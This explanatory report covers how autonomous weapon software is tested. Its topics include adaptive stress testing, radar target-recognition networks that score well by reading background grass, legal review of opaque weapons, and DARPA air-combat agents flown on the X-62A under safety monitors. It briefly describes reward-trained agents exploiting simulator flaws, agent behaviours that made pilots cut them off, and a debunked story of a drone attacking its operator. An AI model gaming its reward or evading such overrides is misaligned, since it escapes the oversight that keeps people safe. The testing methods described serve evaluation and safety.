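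*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a civilian test of flight-management software, which predicts an aircraft's path. Adaptive stress testing found more failures than random sampling did, and the failures it found were more severe and more probable. Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

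Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and searched for situations in which only the new system failed. This method would suit weapons whose software changes often, because it looks for what an update has made worse. The failures it finds are also clearly avoidable, since the old version avoided them. But it misses faults that both versions share, so testers still have to search the new version by itself.

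### From found failures to failure rates

When either method finds a failure, testers can replay it and inspect the recordings to find out whether the fault lies in the weapon's software, the simulator or the score. If the software is at fault, the failure disproves any claim that the weapon always behaves correctly in the simulated conditions, but it does not show how often the weapon would fail in use.

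In the invented underwater mission, the vehicle failed in 26 of the 49 simulations, or 53 per cent, because the search was designed to find the boundary between success and failure. If the patch with the programming error did not exist and 99 per cent of real missions had a current and a route length both below 50, at most 1 per cent would fail.

Testers can correct for this if they know how often the search chose each kind of scenario. They multiply each failure by the scenario's share of the operational profile, *w*, and divide it by its share of the search, *q*. With *N* runs, the estimated failure probability is

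*p = (1/N) · Σ w/q*, summed over the runs that failed.

The netting makes the munition fail 9 times out of 10 and appears in one situation out of 10,000, so the true rate of failures caused by netting is 0.00009. If a search spends half of its 1,000 runs on this netting and finds 450 failures, each one counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. The estimated rate is then 450 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00009, which is correct. A thousand random trials would probably have found no failures.

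The testers can also reuse these runs to recalculate the estimate under a different assumption about the enemy. If the enemy hangs the netting on every truck and the munition encounters nothing else, *w* becomes 1, each failure counts for 2, and the estimate rises to 0.9.

The correction fails for scenarios the search had no chance of selecting, because only scenarios that were run can be weighted. It is also difficult to apply to RAPT, whose choices depend on the results of earlier runs. A simpler approach is to search first, fix the failures it finds, and then run a separate set of random trials from the operational profile on the repaired version. The zero-failure test then applies to those trials.

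A search that finds no failures does not by itself put a limit on the probability of failure. After 100,000 adaptive runs without a failure, it would be wrong to apply the zero-failure formula and claim a limit of 3 in 100,000, because the runs were not drawn from the operational profile. The result shows that a particular search, with a particular score and budget, found nothing. It is stronger evidence if the same search has found faults that testers planted. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability can guarantee a system's performance, because they do not try every scenario.

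Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, whose probability can be far lower than the overall failure rate. Suppose the most likely path to a failure has a probability of one in a million per mission, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of one in ten million. Together, the other paths cause a failure about once in 1,000 missions, a thousand times as often as the path that the search reports.

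### An enemy inside the simulation

In war, the probabilities are doubtful. If testers enter the netting as a 1 in 10,000 event, adaptive stress testing will rank it below many more ordinary failures, although an enemy who knows about the weakness will use it constantly. For deliberate actions, testers could replace the probability with an estimate of how much money, time and risk each trick would require of the enemy. The search would then look for the trick that defeats the weapon and requires the least.

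A simulated enemy should also be able to react during the mission. RAPT sets up a scenario before the mission starts, whereas the learning program in adaptive stress testing chooses a new disturbance at every step. It could learn to wait until the munition is committed to attacking a launcher, then move the launcher under a roof and leave a decoy outside. Because it can run many thousands of simulations, it may find combinations that no human tester would have tried.

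A learned enemy does only what its reward encourages. If it is rewarded only for making the munition miss, it will not learn to lure the munition into attacking a hospital. It may also exploit simulator errors that no real enemy could use, such as a simulated camera that loses any object moving at exactly ten metres per second. It trains against the actual software, while a real enemy may have only wreckage and a few observed attacks to study. Its successes therefore tend to overstate what an enemy could do in the first weeks of a war, and are a better guide to what one might do after capturing an intact munition.

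A human opponent is much slower than a program. At ten minutes per engagement, one person can play 48 in an eight-hour day. But an experienced officer knows tactics that nobody has written into a reward, and can judge whether a trick would work outside the simulator. If the simulator has no netting, neither a person nor a program can hang it on a truck, but the officer can point out that it is missing and the testers can add it.

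## What target-recognition networks respond to

A simulator contains only what its programmers have built, so searching simulations gives little evidence about perception. Researchers need images of real objects from real sensors to study perception. For military vehicles, they have mostly used MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of American radar images from the 1990s. The networks they train on it are research software and do not control any weapon, but they do the same job as the loitering munition's image software. Experiments on these networks show that much of a nearly perfect score can come from the ground around the vehicle.

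### The MSTAR test

Synthetic aperture radar builds one detailed image from the echoes that a moving aircraft receives at many points along its path. It works at night and through cloud. In an MSTAR image, the vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points in the centre. The vehicle blocks the beam, which leaves a dark shadow behind it. The grass around the vehicle and shadow produces a speckled echo called clutter.

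*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the area covered by an image as a square 38.4 metres on each side, and the maximum vehicle size as 9.5 metres long and 3.6 metres wide. Even the largest vehicle therefore fills little more than 2 per cent of the image.

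The standard test uses 3,671 training images, taken with the radar looking down at an angle of 17 degrees, and 3,203 test images, taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now label about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

Apart from those two degrees, the training and test sets are very similar. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that both show the vehicles from almost the same compass directions and against the same background. Some researchers use a smaller version with 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. According to the serial numbers in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), this version has only one vehicle of each type, and the same ten vehicles appear in both sets. A network could score well on it by recognising those particular vehicles or the grass around them.

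The 3,203 test images cannot be treated as independent trials from a trusted operational profile, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates and most of the public images come from a single site. If they could, there would be enough of them for a score of 99.1 per cent to put the true error rate between about 0.6 and 1.3 per cent.

### Removing the vehicle from the picture

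By 2005, Schumacher and colleagues had warned that recognition software could score well on the MSTAR dataset by exploiting the background clutter that training and test images share. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) calls this one of the dataset's major flaws.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect with a modern network. He blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how the grass indicated the vehicle type, because the details of how the images were collected are not public. The height, density and wetness of grass all affect its radar echo, so the ground under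 one vehicle may have differed from that under the next.

Shaya also did the reverse, keeping only the central 64 by 64 pixels, and the network scored 98.5 per cent. He concludes that the vehicle alone is enough for a high score. But that square is about 19 metres wide, and even the largest vehicle fills less than a tenth of it, so it still contained plenty of grass. An earlier experiment that he cites, from 2018, is better evidence because Heiligers and Huizing cut the vehicles out along their outlines. They reported 97.2 per cent for the vehicles alone and 77.0 per cent for the shadows alone.

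These experiments show that the vehicle, the shadow and the grass each carry enough information to identify the type. They do not show which of the three a network uses when all are present, because each experiment trained a new network on the altered images. Belloni and colleagues instead used a network trained on whole images and altered only the test images. According to Shaya, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent without the grass and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. On their face, these figures suggest that the grass mattered nearly as much as the vehicle, but part of the fall may have occurred because the network had not been trained on images of a vehicle surrounded by black.

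### Dividing the credit

Shapley values measure how much the vehicle, the shadow and the background each contribute to one trained network's score for the correct vehicle type. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each player adds.

In an invented example, testers have an image of a T-72 tank with three parts: vehicle, shadow and background. They give the network every combination of these parts, replacing any missing parts with noise, and set the score for pure noise to 0. The network's score for "T-72" is 4 for the vehicle alone, 2 for the shadow and 3 for the background. It is 7 for vehicle and shadow, 8 for vehicle and background, 6 for shadow and background, and 12 for the whole image. The testers then add the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each part raises the score.

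| Order of adding | Vehicle adds | Shadow adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, background | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Vehicle, background, shadow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shadow, vehicle, background | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Shadow, background, vehicle | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Background, vehicle, shadow | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Background, shadow, vehicle | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

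The three averages add up to 12, the score for the whole image, and the background gets a third of the credit. In general, for *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]*

where *S* runs through every set of parts that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of parts in the set, and *v* is the network's score. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With three parts, testers need eight scores. If they treated each of the 16,384 pixels as a separate part, they would need 2¹⁶³⁸⁴, so they work with whole regions.

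A background that receives a third of the credit for a network's score does not necessarily account for a third of its accuracy. Without the background, the score for "T-72" drops from 12 to 7, but the answer stays correct as long as every other type scores less than 7.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated these values for eight networks on MSTAR. Four of them show the range:

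| Network | Vehicle | Shadow | Background | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 98.2% |

The background's share of the credit was largest in the network with the highest test accuracy, where it was half of the total. AM-CNN's accuracy was only one point lower, but its background share was little more than half as large. Comparing the two networks' test scores would not reveal this difference. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle's value was negative for the four types that stood out least from their surroundings, so adding the vehicle to the picture made the correct answer less likely.

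Li and colleagues replaced missing regions with noise because black pixels would resemble a radar shadow. A different replacement would change the scores and therefore the shares, so the shares are better for comparing networks than as exact measurements.

### New ground and new angles

A network can use the background only while the ground stays the same. In their other 2023 paper, Li and colleagues trained A-ConvNet to tell apart three vehicle types on one MSTAR grassland, then tested it on two others. It labelled 69.1 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 98.1 per cent on the standard test with ten types. Masking the background and the shadow raised accuracy on the new grasslands to 85.3 per cent but lowered it on the standard test to 94.9 per cent, so the standard test alone would have made masking look harmful.

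The same team built a network that learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, and it scored 94.8 per cent on the new grasslands. It did much worse on a larger collection that *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced as a successor to MSTAR. A radar on a drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory and a wood, and on sandstone and bare soil. When training and test images came from all five places, the best network scored 96.4 per cent. When the networks trained only on sandstone and bare soil and had to recognise vehicles in the other three places, the network that separates vehicles from their surroundings did best, with 33.6 per cent.

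Shaya repeated his experiment on these images:

| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same places | ATRNet-STAR, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the new places, the network's accuracy was 74 points lower than on images from the training scenes. Removing the distant background recovered 8 of those points, so the background had been causing some of its errors. Fixing that problem alone would still leave the network wrong more than two times out of three. His squares still included some ground close to the vehicle, which may account for more of the loss. The vehicle's own echo also changes, because buildings and trees block the beam or add echoes of their own.

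Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched his first network on whole images but scored 4 to 6 points higher with the vehicle removed, so it had extracted more from the background. He suggests that it learned the texture of terrain during pretraining, when it filled in hidden parts of radar images, though he has not tested this. His paper is a single-author preprint, but he ran each experiment three times and published the code.

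Liu and colleagues also changed the viewing angle and the radar. Networks trained on images taken at 15 degrees reached an accuracy of at best 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees, 45.1 per cent at 45 and 21.3 per cent at 60. For networks trained on views from only one sixth of the compass, the best score on the other directions was 29.0 per cent. Changes to the radar lowered accuracy less. The best network scored about 89 per cent after a change of frequency band and 85 per cent after a change of polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves. Moving to a different radar usually changes several things at once. *SED-FOD* (2026), for example, sets up four transfers between American radars that differ in frequency, viewing angle and surroundings, so a drop in accuracy there could be due to any of these differences.

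These results are a problem for a weapon because an enemy can decide where to park a vehicle and which way to point it. A commander can choose the weapon's angle of approach, and Shaya's results help show how much that angle matters. He kept the number of training images fixed and varied only the angles. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

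Gaps in the training data can also be hard to notice. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It labelled those ten correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types. It recognised those 30 fairly well, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya calls the errors confident, but his results are counts of labels, not confidence scores, and his network could not answer "unknown". He recommends that the system pass an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training angle for a possible type is too far from the angle of the image. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to ask, so it would have to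 hold its fire in such cases.

### Disguise

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the things a recognition system must withstand. None of the seven test settings in ATRNet-STAR includes netting or decoys. In the closest test on MSTAR, a simulation, Li and colleagues set randomly placed squares of pixels on or near the vehicle to zero. With squares of up to 15 by 15 pixels (4.5 metres a side), A-ConvNet's accuracy fell from 98.1 to 74.8 per cent.

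This probably understates what an enemy could do. A random square may cover nothing important, whereas an enemy who has captured the weapon can try netting in different positions until the label changes. Real netting also produces its own echo, so disguise tests would need real vehicles under real nets.

### Testing an explanation

Testers would save a lot of work if they could see what a network was responding to. A saliency map is a picture meant to mark the pixels that matter most for a decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Heiligers and Huizing made saliency maps for MSTAR using Grad-CAM and found that their network depended on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

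A map can look convincing and still be wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the decision, and testers have to check this separately, just as they would with the written reasons of a language model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple check. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A map that explains the network should therefore change when the weights do. For the function

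*f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*

the gradient is the pair (*w₁*, *w₂*), so new weights give a new explanation. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, in some runs one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after.

Some saliency maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports this for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. Its maps looked similar even after the whole network was randomised, because the method is essentially an edge detector. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), another method's map of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients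 unmodified did respond to the random weights.

In a radar image, the strongest edges are usually where a bright vehicle meets dull grass. A saliency map that merely detected edges would mark the vehicle even if the network had used only the grass, and a reviewer who trusted the map would approve the network.

Researchers disagree about how much the randomisation check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison, and describes other tasks on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. A method that fails on one set of photographs may therefore work elsewhere. Passing the check is also only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

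An intervention test is more direct because testers alter the feature named in the explanation and observe the output. If a map indicates that the network recognised a tank by its gun barrel, they can remove the barrel from the image and see whether the label changes. If it indicates that the grass did not matter, they can paste the tank onto other grass. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found an accuracy of only 50 to 60 per cent on MSTAR when they swapped the clutter in the test images. Pasting can leave a visible seam, so testers should also paste some vehicles onto fresh grass from the part of the site where those vehicles were imaged, to measure any loss of accuracy caused by the pasting itself.

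Li and colleagues used an intervention to find out what it was about the grass that helped. They suspected its brightness relative to the vehicle, which they measured in decibels as

*SCR = 20 log₁₀ (average vehicle brightness / average background brightness)*

This ratio differed between vehicle types but was similar in training and test images, so networks could use it to tell the vehicles apart. The researchers rescaled the background in each image to give a random ratio, for example between 11 and 14 decibels. If the vehicle's average brightness is 100 and the background's is 20, the ratio is 14 decibels, and raising the background to 28 lowers it to 11. After the rescaling, the background's share of the credit fell. Large networks still used the background, which the researchers attribute to the texture of the grass, since rescaling had left it intact. A saliency map could have shown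 that the grass mattered, but not whether the networks were using its brightness or its texture.

### Whether a weapon must be explainable

These findings bear on the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, must hold a formal review, but no state may use a weapon that cannot distinguish between military and civilian targets. The reviewer must therefore judge how the weapon will behave, usually from test results.

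In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written as DARPA was about to assess the first phase of a programme on explainable AI, Salmanowitz (2018) accepted that explanations would not improve a weapon's ability to tell soldiers from civilians, but thought they would reveal the limits of that ability. She also suggested allowing a weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. The randomisation experiments show a risk in this proposal. If the criterion were that the saliency map must mark the vehicle, a map that only detects edges would meet it almost every time.

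Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, make the stronger claim that using a fully opaque system could violate the law of armed conflict. They find difficulties at three stages. During the review, the state cannot be sure that good test results will carry over to real inputs, and developers cannot correct a weakness they do not understand. Before an attack, the commander must judge whether it would be proportionate, which requires some idea of how the weapon will react to the circumstances. After an unlawful attack, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and, in serious cases, prosecute those responsible.

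Prosecution is difficult because criminal law seldom punishes people for results they could not foresee. Kwik and Van Engers cite an American case in which a trader's software placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court convicted him largely because a witness testified that he had asked for that function. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. They warn that opacity could protect commanders and designers by keeping them ignorant.

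The philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that explainability matters as much as others claim. His comparison of a weapon's user to a dog's owner gives this doubt some support, because the owner can predict the dog without knowing how its brain works. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal also condemned a weapon on its outward behaviour alone. Kwik and Van Engers mention that it regarded the Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb.

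Kwik and Van Engers concede to the sceptics that the law does not expressly ban opaque systems or demand perfect accuracy, and that a commander in the field needs a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do but not an account of its algorithm. They also concede that more transparent software may perform worse and so kill more civilians. According to the Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch research centre for international law, the two have since proposed a guideline for balancing explainability against performance.

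Legal reviewers still had no settled answer in 2026. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, poses ten questions, including whether good test results are enough if the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He also asks whether it matters that people make mistakes too. He replies that people's errors can usually be understood and learned from, while the cause of a machine's error may stay hidden. He doubts that states fighting for survival would give up an effective weapon just because nobody can explain it. He expects them to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with higher thresholds for more dangerous uses.

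The MSTAR results are a clear case of networks giving right answers for the wrong reasons, and they support Kwik and Van Engers' worry about the review. A reviewer who knew only that a network had scored 99 per cent would not have known that it might fail on another field. The test did not measure performance on other fields, so it cannot be defended in the usual way, as a measure of the behaviour people care about.

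The evidence also supports the sceptics, because researchers found all of this by testing the networks from the outside. They covered the vehicle, swapped the grass, moved to new terrain and recorded the outputs. Even the Shapley values need only inputs and scores, so nobody had to understand the weights or have the network produce an explanation. Some methods designed to explain networks would have given false reassurance. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) proposes a recogniser whose reasoning people can follow, but says that current deep networks for radar images still lack comprehensive interpretability. If reviewers had to wait for fully interpretable networks, they could approve very little, while a background test takes about two extra training runs.

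Kwik and Van Engers object to *fully* opaque systems, and cite the view that commanders could probably make informed decisions if they understood how inputs affect outputs. Experiments like Shaya's show how inputs affect outputs, so reviewers could require them without requiring a readable network. Reviewers could ask for the accuracy with the vehicle removed, the accuracy on ground that was absent from training, and the distance to the nearest training angle, then approve the weapon only for the terrain and angles where it passed.

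Testers can visit only a few places, so knowing the cause of a failure is still useful in a way that more test scores are not. A reviewer who knows that a network depends on the texture of grass, for example, can expect trouble in places the testers never visited. But the reviewer needs a complete explanation. On ATRNet-STAR, the distant background explained only a small part of the failure, so a reviewer who blamed the background and approved a version corrected for it would have been badly wrong.

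Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail, and to test for each one. Work on MSTAR suggests that this is too much to ask, since researchers needed years of experiments to separate brightness from texture in pictures of ten vehicles on grass. A list also helps only if people use it, and although researchers knew about the shared clutter by 2005, Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

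Experiments can also help after an attack, if the weapon transmitted its last image before it exploded. Investigators could give the same software that image with a different background and see whether it still classified the civilian truck as a launcher. If the classification changed, that would identify the background as a cause of the error, though it could not establish anyone's intent. If the review had reported that the network failed on unfamiliar terrain, a commander who had read the report could hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable.

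## Air-combat agents from simulation to a real aircraft

Unlike a target-recognition network, whose label for one image has no effect on the next image, a program that flies a fighter aircraft changes its own situation with every movement of the controls. DARPA and the U.S. Air Force have tested such programs, called agents, first in a simulator and since December 2022 on real aircraft. These aircraft were test beds with pilots on board, not fielded weapons.

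### Inputs, controls and rewards

The flights grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA competition in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams built agents for simulated dogfights (close-range fights between two aircraft). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second.

The agent learned by reinforcement, like the program that searches for failures in adaptive stress testing. Training gradually adjusted the agent's neural network to favour the actions that led to the highest total reward. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy.

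Fifty times per simulated second, Lockheed's agent received its own position, speed, attitude and fuel level, along with the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health", all without sensor noise. It responded by setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle.

The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

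*D = (3000 − d) / 2500*

The cone is only about 35 feet wide at a range of 1,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

An untrained agent might never get its opponent into the cone, so a reward for damage alone could leave it with nothing to learn from. With advice from fighter pilots, the team added rewards for intermediate steps, such as closing in from behind, and a penalty for flying low. At a height of *h* feet, the penalty was

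*r = −4 · [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))]*

which is practically zero at 1,500 feet, −2 at 1,300 and nearly −4 at 1,200.

The finished agent had three policies trained on different rewards, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three tried to get behind the opponent. The other two, called shooters, received no extra reward for being behind it, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

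A penalty discourages low flying but does not prevent it. The team evaluated 13 versions of the agent in 300 engagements each, and these versions lost 30 of the 3,900 engagements by flying too low. The version the team entered in the final had no such losses. If its 300 engagements were independent, the zero-failure formula would put its rate of such losses below about 1 in 100, but the engagements reused the same 50 scenarios, each played from both sides against three opponents.

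A badly chosen reward can also encourage unwanted behaviour. A widely reported 2023 story about a simulated Air Force drone that attacked its own operator to earn more points is not an example, because no such simulation took place, as Wood (2023) explains in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*

Lockheed's team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose it on another. Given identical inputs, the same network gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently. These differences compounded as the agent made fifty decisions a second. The team made the results consistent by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. Test records for a weapon therefore need to specify the processor as well as the software version, because a new processor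 could change the outcome of a fight.

### Five wins against a pilot

In the final in August 2020, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed's and then fought a human pilot, call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues, who organised the competition at Johns Hopkins APL, reports that the agent won all five engagements. The two sides started from neutral positions at various altitudes, and Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won mostly with very accurate shots as the aircraft first met. Banger survived these early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively, but still lost.

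If the five fights were independent, the result supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a win rate for the agent of at least 55 per cent against this pilot under these conditions. The conditions favoured the agent. DeMay and colleagues list its "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the trials. The headset was meant to give Banger equivalent information, but he had to read it from a display while the agent received exact numbers.

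The agent also had fewer rules to follow than a pilot in a real aircraft. The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained it to obey the rules that keep pilots safe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations also left out the limits beyond which a manoeuvre would damage the airframe, and developers added these before the live flights. In live flight, the agents may therefore have been unable to do some of what made them successful in 2020.

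### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the AI agents' first flights in the aircraft, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew it against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, which DARPA did not describe.

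DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

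Such quick updates help developers but leave little evidence about any one version. Even if a single unchanged version had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the zero-failure formula would only put its failure rate below about 13 per cent per flight. Each flight contained several tests, but the tests were spread over many versions and several developers' agents.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler reports that in these passes the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the results were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents fought as well in the air as in the simulator.

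The agents still did not have to find their opponent. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the opponent supplied its own data, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits per second that the aircraft would first have to interpret. The flights therefore tested whether an agent could control a real aircraft and outmanoeuvre an opponent whose position it already had, but not whether it could detect and identify one.

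### Safety rules in the air

The team checked how the agents behaved towards other aircraft and the ground. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a page by one of the developers, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the criteria for stopping a fight and describes the aim as "near-zero" safety violations. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says the agent followed all the training rules.

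Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they had not taken control in the earlier flights either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports a different account from Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security. He said many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation made the test pilots switch the agent off immediately.

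The two accounts may describe different flights, or Hefron may have meant only emergencies. Even if no pilot used the switch, that would not prove the agents stayed within every limit, because the X-62A also has automatic safety trips. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that these trips protected the aircraft so well that the team could rate every test as low risk, even with "completely unproven robots" at the controls. A full account would have to list how often the trips activated, and why.

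### Missile evasion in 2025

A later project, Have Remy, focused on the transfer from simulation to flight. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed developed dozens of agents, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights on the X-62A in autumn 2025. The missiles in these flights were simulated.

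The developers trained the agents in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. If the real aircraft takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a command, an agent trained only on a delay of 0.1 seconds may fly badly, whereas one trained on delays from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds has already had to handle a delay of that length. If the real delay is 0.5 seconds, that range was too narrow. The method therefore depends on which conditions the developers vary and how widely they vary them.

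Three participants, one of them from Lockheed, told the magazine that the transfer had worked. They did not judge the project by how many missiles the agents evaded, because evasion was impossible in some scenarios. That is reasonable, but it makes the remaining gap between simulation and flight the important figure, and the participants did not say how large it was. The Aviationist (2026) quotes a Lockheed press release that mentions new algorithms for monitoring how closely the agents reproduced their simulated performance. A published comparison of predicted and flown paths would be much stronger evidence than the participants' agreement.

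### Enforcing a minimum altitude

Testers can let an unproven agent fly if something else reliably stops it from crashing. In run-time assurance, a simpler, separately checked component overrides the main system when the main system nears a safety limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such component, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot, but it could handle an agent's commands in the same way.

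One of their tests had a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet. Suppose an agent dives towards that limit at 600 feet per second, with the nose 20 degrees below the horizon. The component repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's altitude, speed and attitude.
2. It predicts how low the aircraft would go if the component took over now and flew a prepared backup manoeuvre.
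3. It subtracts the minimum altitude from the lowest predicted altitude, which gives the margin *m*.
4. It mixes the agent's command with the backup command according to the margin.

The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A was a turn at constant altitude. A wings-level pull-up is easier to calculate. From the equations that Singletary and colleagues use for wings-level flight, an aircraft at a constant speed *V* that pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity, with no delay, loses

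*ΔH = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)]*

before it levels off, where θ is the angle of the dive and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pull-up at 3 g, this is about 330 feet.

The backup's share of the command is

*λ = e^(−βm)*

and the agent has the rest. The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. With an invented value of 0.005 per foot, the shares in this dive are:

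| Altitude (feet) | Lowest point after a pull-up | Margin | Backup's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,670 | 970 | 1% |
| 19,400 | 19,070 | 370 | 16% |
| 19,130 | 18,800 | 100 | 61% |
| 19,030 | 18,700 | 0 | 100% |

In practice, the dive would become shallower as the backup's share of control grew, and the agent would keep some control for longer. The mathematical guarantee comes from the last row, where the margin is zero and the backup has full control. A zero margin means the backup manoeuvre, started from that point, just stays within the limit. The proof does not depend on how the agent works, so it holds even if the agent is a neural network that people cannot interpret or has learned something absurd.

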